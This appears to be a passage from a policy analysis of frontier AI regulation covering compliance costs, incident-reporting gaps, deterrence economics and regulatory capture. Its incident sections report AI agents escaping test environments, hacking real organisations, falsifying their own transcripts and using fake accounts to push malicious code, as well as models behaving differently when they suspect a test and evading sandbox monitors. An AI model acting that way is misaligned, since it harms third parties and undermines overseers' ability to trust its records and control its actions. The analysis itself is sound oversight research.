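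| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one | Same as California | Required |

If a model causes a death that meets every law's definition, and nobody else is in danger, New York requires a report within 72 hours, the EU within ten days and California within 15 days. Sending all three reports by the earliest deadline takes little effort. It is harder to decide, in the first hours after an accident, whether it must be reported under each law.

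In another invented example, the shared core of the work costs $2 million and adapting it to each law costs $200,000. Complying with the EU's law and three state laws would then cost $2.8 million, compared with $8.8 million if the company started afresh for each. Replacing the three state laws with a single federal law would bring the total down to $2.4 million, saving $400,000. But if Illinois rejected an outside evaluation that the company had already bought for the EU, a second one might cost $720,000, more than the federal law would save on paperwork. The states and the EU could avoid that by accepting each other's tests.

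### A single federal law

The Trump administration wants Congress to replace the state laws with one light national framework. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress had already considered and dropped a ten-year ban on such laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would impose duties much like the states' own and suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

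The case for replacing state laws with a single federal law is that one definition, one deadline and one office would spare companies repeated work, and that a federal regulator could build expertise that fifty states can't each afford. A single law would also stop one large state from setting the rules for the whole country.

CSIS objected that the states have been useful test beds. They tried shutdown powers, bans on risky releases and compulsory audits, and legislators mostly dropped these ideas after seeing how companies and experts reacted. If Congress had passed a law in 2024, it might have locked in one of these ideas or left frontier models unregulated. CSIS wanted Congress to build on the ideas that had survived.

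The state laws have become so similar that Congress has less duplication to remove and less experimentation to protect. A federal law with the same duties and a properly staffed office would probably be an improvement. Suspending the state laws before such an office exists would save companies a few hundred thousand dollars each, on the invented figures, but leave nobody to receive their incident reports. No American law would change what the EU requires.

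### The same bill for a smaller company

Writing a framework takes about as long at a company with one product as at a company with twenty. The table compares three possible annual costs, all from earlier estimates, with three levels of revenue.

| Annual bill | $100M revenue | $500M revenue | $10B revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8M (reporting only) | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.008% |
| $17M (50-person team) | 17% | 3.4% | 0.17% |
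| $86M (250-person team) | 86% | 17% | 0.9% |

Relative to revenue, a company just over the $500 million line in California and New York carries 20 times the burden of one with $10 billion, while a rival with $499 million escapes most of the duties. When the rules only require reporting, the added cost is too small to change what companies do, since one growing fast enough to reach the line would hardly give up sales to save $0.8 million. If the cost were $17 million, a slow-growing company might well try to stay below the line. California uses the previous calendar year's revenue, which gives companies some warning.

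A revenue threshold protects small companies, but it also exempts a company that has raised billions from investors and sells very little. A compute threshold covers that company, but it becomes a weaker guide to who can afford to comply as chips get cheaper. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's and isn't paired with a revenue test, so the AI Act can impose its heaviest duties on a company that spent a few million dollars on a training run. The Code's exemptions for models no more capable than existing ones matter most to such companies.

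Legislators have also tried to regulate cheap but powerful models. A Michigan bill would cover models that cost more than $5 million in computing, but only if their developer had spent over $100 million on models in the past year, which would exempt small start-ups. CSIS thought this was aimed at DeepSeek-R1, whose reported cost of $6 million left out much of the work behind it.

Small testing firms can face a burden too. Illinois and Michigan would put duties on outside evaluators as well as developers, with possible penalties. CSIS warned that this could drive independent researchers out of the work, which would leave developers with fewer testers to choose from, probably at higher prices.

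### Developers that give their models away

An open-weight developer can test a model before release and publish a framework as easily as any other developer. But it can't monitor how people use the copies they run on their own computers, cut off a user, or report an accident it never hears about. If the AI Office ordered a recall, the developer couldn't remove those copies.

The rules make some allowance for this. The EU's Code acknowledges that monitoring open models after release is difficult, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the Code encourages developers of these models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on the model. SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only the copies that a developer controlled, and none of the newer state bills includes such a duty. Open release therefore remains possible, but a developer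 that can't correct a mistake later has to test more thoroughly before it publishes the weights, which costs more and takes longer. That is a heavy burden for a small company, but it follows from a real difference in risk between open and closed models.

### Using AI to comply

O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, argue that debates about these costs overlook AI's ability to do compliance work. They expect AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to do a growing share of it. Agents could try to break a model's safeguards, run standard tests, look for security holes, follow changes in the law, and write and file reports. Some frontier developers already use AI to attack their own models' safeguards. If the rules stay the same, compliance should become cheaper, and estimates that assume human labour will be too high.

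They would also use an "automatability trigger" to tie the start of a rule to that ability. In their example, a law would penalise the unauthorised export of a model that substantially helps an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated test for such models existed. The test would have to have false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%, be available to every covered company, cost at most $10,000 per model, and produce a summary that people can check.

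Sixty days of expert work on one risk might cost $180,000, which is 18 times that price. A threshold exempts small companies, whereas the trigger would cap the cost for every company covered. Software firms would also learn from the trigger that a market for such a test was coming.

O'Keefe and Frazier accept that the main danger is that the ability to cause harm may arrive before the cheap test does, leaving no rule in force when it is most needed. They also admit that the trigger would be hard to design. Showing that a test misses only 1% of dangerous models requires a reliable way to know which models are dangerous, and at present that takes slow trials with human experts. Even with a 1% error rate, many of the flagged models would be harmless if few models are dangerous. If 10 models in 1,000 were dangerous, the test would find nearly all of them but also wrongly flag about 10 of the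 other 990, so about half the flagged models would be harmless.

A trigger suits a paperwork duty better than a rule meant to prevent catastrophe, because little is lost if a quarterly report starts a year late. For the worst risks, governments would do better to apply the rule immediately to the largest developers, since they can pay for human testers, and use the trigger only for smaller companies.

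Their paper also proposes that a company that properly uses an approved compliance tool could face fewer inspections, or that a court could presume it had followed the rules unless the regulator showed otherwise. Regulators would have to withhold these benefits from companies that fed the tool misleading information, and they would still need expert staff to detect it.

Automation wouldn't remove every cost. An AI agent can't guard a data centre, and some tests need people because they are meant to find out what a human attacker would try. Automation also can't shorten a waiting period set by law. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a six-month wait before a developer may distribute a model's weights, which would mainly affect open-weight developers. If AI did nine tenths of the 250-person team's work, the team's annual cost would drop from $86 million to about $9 million, but an eight-week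 statutory delay would still cost the developer in the first example $308 million.

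## What regulators know and who tells them

The estimates so far assume that officials can find out what they need to know, but often they can't without the developer's help. A developer's staff know how a model behaved in training, what their colleagues use it for and what went wrong last week. Officials learn these things only when somebody tells them, usually the company they oversee.

### Four things to find out

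To oversee a frontier developer, a regulator has to know what the developer's models can do, how well its safeguards work, how it uses the models internally and what has gone wrong.

| | Who knows first | How regulators find out |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The developer | Published test results, voluntary testing before release, reports under the EU's Code, outside evaluators |
| Safeguards | The developer | Published frameworks, outside testers' attacks, formal requests |
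| Internal use | The developer, and normally nobody else | Summaries under California's law, whistleblowers |
| Incidents | The developer or the victim | Company announcements, compulsory reports, victims, formal requests |

Governments are best informed about capabilities, through AISI's voluntary tests in Britain and the Code's model reports in the EU. After release, anyone with an account can test a model, so outsiders would probably expose a company that badly understated what its model could do. The public sees fewer government test results than it did because the American centre has stopped publishing some of them.

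Outsiders can check only some of a developer's safeguards. Testers can quickly find out whether a chatbot's filters work by trying to get dangerous help from it, but this doesn't show them how many employees can copy the model's weights. The AI Office therefore had to ask developers about theft in its first formal requests.

Internal use is even harder for regulators to monitor, because a developer's engineers may work for months with a model that no customer ever sees. California receives quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, points out that these summaries include only the assessments a developer chooses to make. A company can therefore report less by assessing its models less carefully. Whistleblowers are the only source that doesn't depend on the company's cooperation,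 and regulators can't count on one coming forward.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved joined the attack. Agents also got round the barriers meant to keep them apart, and some falsified the transcripts of their own work. The falsified transcripts should worry a regulator, because an investigation normally starts from the company's records, and an honest company could have unknowingly handed over a false account.

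OpenAI announced the breach and reported it to the AI Office. LawAI found that OpenAI had not reported an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, the public registry where programmers share code for the Ruby language, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office, or whether it did so within the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

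Anthropic's incidents show that the developer may not know either. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering files requested by METR, an outside organisation, and that these contained a fourth case, from about seven months earlier, in January.

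Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic found no further cases as serious as the four. A regulator could hardly repeat this review by hand, because reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would take about 153,000 hours, or some 90 people working for a year. Officials who wanted to check the result would have to use AI too, quite possibly the developer's own.

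The British government learned of one incident because its own staff at AISI were running the test. They had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected file from a simulated network, with the model's safeguards against hacking turned off and internet access deliberately allowed. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

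AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. It could not resume most of its testing until around the end of September, after it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned some of the tests. Several of its teams did this work, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes. No budget estimate for a testing body has included the cost of such work. A government that tests dangerous models needs containment as good as a developer's, and it loses weeks of testing when containment fails.

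### The gap in the reporting duty

The AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported, but its definition of a serious incident may not cover all three of OpenAI's. Legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems with a particular purpose and did not revise it when they added the rules on general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

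Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and nobody died. That leaves harm to property, which in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects. So on a literal reading, OpenAI was not required to report anything.

The Commission has tried to close the gap. Its guidelines treat a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model as a serious incident, and the Code of Practice does the same for a breach that the company's model contributed to. LawAI thinks this is the right reading, since the reports are meant to inform the regulator of risks it can't see. But the guidelines don't bind courts or companies, and the Code is voluntary, so a company's lawyers can still choose the narrow reading.

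It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model before its developer puts it on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, during the incident. Sol's involvement probably brought the breach within the Act, in which case OpenAI's report had to cover the internal model as well. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the breach to the EU.

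California's definition is narrower. SB 53 makes the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury, and its general category covers only harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which few developers could judge with confidence in the days after an accident. Under these definitions, an incident in which an agent escapes and hacks another company will often not be reportable. A report has to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a short description. The state can't use SB 53 to demand a follow-up.

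Nobody outside OpenAI knows why it reported one incident and not another. Legal doubt may explain part of it, as LawAI suggests. Hugging Face's engineers were also likely to work out what had happened in the breach there, whereas the operators of a public registry see malicious packages all the time and may not be able to tell who sent them.

### What the AI Office had to ask for

The AI Office sent its formal requests about the summer's incidents after judging the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder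 to monitor.

Months after the companies' first announcements, the only body with legal powers over frontier models in Europe still had to ask basic questions, such as how many incidents there had been. The European Commission says that on 9 October it also called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel to discuss models escaping their developers' control. Most of the panel's members are academics, who know the research well but have no more access to the companies' logs than the officials do.

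In the first week of December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The companies may have a strong defence, because the Act exempts research and the models escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the courts side with the companies, the Office will have learned a good deal about the incidents but will be unable to penalise anyone for them.

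The United States has no frontier AI regulator, so the request there came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that the agency had sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas over the safety incidents. Subpoenas are compulsory, unlike the American testing centre's agreements. But the FTC is concerned with harm to consumers, which is only loosely connected to whether a model can get out of its test environment.

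### Models that suspect a test

Testing a model directly should free a regulator from relying on the company's word, but it works less well if the model can tell it is being tested. On 2 December 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of its runs in one pre-release test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists this as one of several signs that oversight is getting harder.

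A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act on the thought, and the evidence on what models do conflicts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task measured how agents behave. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The study was a few days' work on a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice called it very tentative. If the pattern held, though, a regulator whose test was recognisable would underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

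Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and a false purpose moved them in the opposite direction from the correct one. So a regulator can't correct every result by the same amount. Only a company with records of real use can run this comparison, so a government tester that finds a worrying result has to ask the developer whether the model behaves the same way in real use.

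Developers can't always interpret their own tests either. In 43% of the automated audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when AISI and Anthropic revisited the hacking incident, but the two organisations disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models suspected they were being tested.

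AISI also tested whether monitors could catch a model breaking out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach. The monitor, another program, saw the model's actions but not its written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The Chinese news site ifeng, which summarised the report, noted that the model refused to try in 64% of runs and that AISI left those runs out of its figure. If they are included, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had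 expected.

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by the safety testing company Apollo Research, argues that tests limited to a model's inputs and outputs can no longer settle whether it deceives people, and that evaluators need to examine its internal workings. This is more expensive because the developer has to give outsiders access to its most valuable secret, the regulator has to protect what it sees, and few people know how to read a model's internals.

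### When hiding pays

Suppose a company knows something that the rules oblige it to report. If it thinks only about money, it complies when

p × fine > gain from hiding

where p is the probability that the regulator finds out and proves the case. Take a company with a turnover of €40 billion that would save €100 million by staying silent. The AI Act's cap of 3% makes the largest possible fine €1.2 billion, so p has to exceed 100 ÷ 1,200, or about 8%.

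That assumes the maximum fine and immediate payment, so it may be harder to achieve than it sounds. In the table, the gain stays at €100 million and the fine varies.

| Fine | Lowest p that makes the company comply |
|---|---|
| €1.2 billion, paid at once | 8% |
| €1.2 billion, paid after five years (discounted at 10% a year) | 13% |
| €300 million, a quarter of the maximum | 33% |
| €120 million, the size of X's fine under the Digital Services Act | 83% |
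| $1 million, California's maximum per violation | None is high enough |

The gain could also be larger. The hypothetical eight-week delay discussed earlier cost a developer $308 million in sales, or about €260 million. Even the maximum fine would deter a company from hiding a test result to avoid such a delay only if the company believed that p was above 22%.

Expertise affects p, which is the product of three probabilities. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, officials have to understand it, and lawyers have to show that it broke a rule. If those chances are 50%, 40% and 40% (invented figures), p is 8%, and our company barely profits from staying silent. If better engineers raised the chance of understanding the evidence to 80%, p would double to 16% and the expected fine would rise from €96 million to €192 million. Doubling the AI Safety unit's staff of 40 would cost about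 €12 million a year, at the €308,000 that each post cost under the Digital Services Act. This comparison is somewhat generous to the extra staff, since nobody knows how much they would raise p.

Engineers can't fix the legal part. If the research exemption covers the summer's incidents, the third probability is zero for similar incidents, and p is also zero.

Companies don't follow the formula exactly. Some of their staff would resign or talk to a journalist, and exposure can lose them customers as well as lead to fines. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach even though it had an argument for not doing so. Still, the formula explains why a large maximum fine doesn't make up for a regulator that can't follow the evidence.

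### What private knowledge costs

A regulator can also go wrong by believing a company about what safety would cost. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) works out the best a regulator can do when a monopolist, such as a power company, knows its cost per unit but the regulator knows only the range of possible costs and how likely each one is. If the regulator allowed whatever price matched the declared cost, every firm would declare a high cost.

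In a hypothetical example, a unit of safety testing costs a developer either €1 million or €2 million, and the regulator thinks the two equally likely. The regulator wants ten units and, for simplicity, pays for them itself. If it pays €20 million, a high-cost developer breaks even and a low-cost one makes €10 million. It could instead offer a choice of six units for €12 million or ten for €16 million. A high-cost developer would take the six units and break even. A low-cost one would make €6 million either way, so it may as well do all ten. The regulator's average payment falls from €20 million to €14 million, but it gets four fewer units if costs are high.

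Baron and Myerson proved that the best policy generally contains some of each loss. It leaves the low-cost firm a profit for not lying, and it accepts too little output from the high-cost firm so that lying looks less attractive. In the simplest version, with no fixed costs, the price the regulator should allow is

price = c + (1 − a) × F(c) ÷ f(c)

Here c is the firm's unit cost, F(c) is the probability that a firm's cost is c or lower, f(c) is the probability density at c, and a is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the regulator gives the firm's profit relative to the benefit to its customers. If costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 2, and the regulator gives profit no weight, the price is 2c − 1. A firm with a cost of 1 charges 1, and a firm with a cost of 2 charges 3. The second firm's price exceeds its cost by 1, and this markup serves only to stop low-cost firms from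 posing as high-cost ones.

AI regulators bargain over duties rather than setting prices or paying for tests, so the same problem leads to rules that are too light. A developer that could meet a strict rule cheaply has an incentive to call it ruinous. California's legislators removed compulsory audits from SB 53 without any independent estimate of what the audits would have cost. Expertise also has a monetary value here. If the regulator in the example knew that testing cost between €1 million and €1.2 million a unit, no developer could keep more than €2 million on ten units.

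The theory assumes that regulators know the full range of possible costs and keep to the agreed terms once the firm has revealed its own. With frontier models, regulators can only guess at that range, and Congress or the Commission can rewrite the rules after learning a company's costs, which gives the company another reason not to reveal them.

*A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes a way to set prices without inside knowledge of a firm's costs. The regulator bases each firm's price on the average cost of the *other* firms. A firm gains nothing by exaggerating its own costs, because they don't affect its price, and it keeps the savings if it cuts them. Shleifer saw something similar in how US Medicare paid hospitals a fixed sum for each diagnosis.

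The method depends on having enough comparable firms. With five developers, if one exaggerates its costs by €4 million, the allowance for each of the others rises by €1 million. With 51 developers, it rises by €80,000. A larger danger is that all the firms exaggerate together. If all five add €4 million, each allowance rises by the full €4 million. Their lawyers meet at the same consultations, so they could arrive at similar numbers without conspiring. Shleifer recognised that collusion could defeat his scheme.

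Frontier developers are also hard to compare, because they test different things and stop testing at different points. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms, including "frontier" and "safe", developers still partly define for themselves. She proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. The taxonomy would make these choices visible while leaving them to the companies. This is a good idea for a regulator with few firms, because it can learn more from the few comparisons available.

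### Depending on the firms

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise better than large ones. When a few members each have a lot at stake, each finds it worthwhile to pay for lobbying, while millions of people with a little at stake don't bother. Frontier developers closely resemble the small group, and the public that an accident would harm resembles the large one.

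*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of regulatory capture in AI policy, draws on interviews with 17 experts about how industry influences the rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 direct advocacy, ten influence over academics and nine information management, meaning control over what officials get to know. The experts' main worry was that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. The study reports opinions and doesn't show how often industry influence changed a rule. But its findings are consistent with the problem officials face when the only people who can explain a technical claim work for the company that made it.

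People move between frontier labs and government. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the AI Office hired one of its strongest recruits from Google. A ban on hiring from labs would be self-defeating, since nearly everyone with the right experience has worked at one. The subtler risk is that an official who expects to apply to a lab next year will not want to seem difficult to it.

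Companies also help to write the rules. In June 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk, and the draft that Parliament approved that month left them out of that category. OpenAI's argument had some merit, because a system's risk often depends on its use. The EU's Code understandably drew on company practice, because hardly anyone else had any practice to draw on. As a result, the standard for judging developers comes partly from what they already found convenient.

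A threat to leave a market works better when there are few sellers. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. It stayed in the EU, and it didn't leave California either, despite later hints that it might. Officials can reasonably discount such threats, though less so when their own government uses the product.

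Governments are growing more dependent on AI developers. In August 2025 the American government's purchasing agency agreed to provide ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Britain's new biosecurity laboratory will use models that OpenAI and Anthropic supply free. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which helps the Commission department that houses the AI Office, has been offered access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández. Each arrangement makes sense by itself, and a cybersecurity agency needs access to the best hacking model to do its job. But an official who considers restricting a model now has to think about which colleagues would lose it.

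### The advantage of watching a few

Having few firms also makes supervision easier, which accounts of regulatory capture tend to leave out. The ECB can keep a standing team on each of its largest banks, and the NRC can station inspectors at every plant. Officials who spend years with one company learn which of its managers exaggerate and what its normal test reports look like. Officials in Brussels could not learn this much about each of 500 developers.

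A handful of firms also attract a lot of attention. Within about four months of the Hugging Face breach, METR, AISI, the AI Office, the FTC and many journalists were examining two companies. Capturing one of these bodies wouldn't silence the others. The AI Act also allows the EU to share some of what it learns with American regulators. Rivals can watch each other too, though they share an interest in light rules and seldom complain about a practice they also follow.

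On balance, having few developers helps a regulator with enough staff to follow each one closely, but hurts one that has to rely on comparing them. The AI Office has about three safety staff per developer, so it is closer to the second case.

### What better information would cost

Most of the remedies cost little compared with the sums discussed so far. The rough costs below assume €308,000 per post, and the staff numbers are illustrative.

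| Remedy | Rough yearly cost to the regulator |
|---|---|
| A clearer duty to report, with two people to read the extra reports | €0.6 million |
| Two resident inspectors at each of 12 developers | €7.4 million |
| Twice as many staff in the AI Safety unit | €12.3 million |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | A share of any fines |

Rewriting the reporting duty should come first. The AI Office could amend its guidelines to state that a model's attack on a third party counts as a serious incident. In California, the governor has ordered officials to propose changes to the law. LawAI recommends that the state require developers to report a list of observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model bypassing its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. The duty would apply to all of a developer's foundation models, released or not. The state could demand records and testimony,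 and companies would have to keep evidence for five years. Companies would bear more of the cost than the state, mostly for searching their logs. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts give an idea of the scale.

A company with a duty to report can still choose not to comply. Reporting an incident guarantees that the regulator knows about it, so it is in the company's interest only if it lowers the expected fine. If the chance of being caught, p, is 8%, a company that reports must face less than an 8% chance of the same fine. A regulator that rarely catches anyone therefore has to be very lenient with companies that report. American aviation takes a similar approach. Pilots who report an unintentional mistake to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names. LawAI suggests a weaker version for the AI Office, which could promise to treat companies that report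 everything as acting in good faith. The promise shouldn't extend to a company that reports the same failure for the third time.

Whistleblowers raise p, the probability of catching a violation, without the regulator having to hire engineers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million. At 10%, a tip that led to a €120 million fine would earn €12 million, enough to make up for the career the informant might lose. The EU's tool for AI whistleblowers offers confidentiality but no reward.

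Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs. Resident inspectors would be most useful for learning how labs use their own models internally, which regulators can't reliably learn any other way. They would also be the officials most at risk of capture, because they would work alongside people paid several times as much. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's own employees before the 737 MAX crashes shows how this can go wrong when the agency behind them is weak. Bank supervisors limit the risk by rotating staff, and the ECB normally moves the head of a bank's supervisory team after three to five years. Labs would no doubt object that inspectors might leak their secrets. Since most of the labs are in California, the EU would also need both the companies and the American government to tolerate the inspectors.

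In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and two other groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Some of that checking needs few people. The AI Office could ask each developer to measure how differently its models behave in tests and in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, and to submit its method with the result. The office would then have the same measurement from several companies, which is the closest thing to a basis for comparison that such a small industry can provide.
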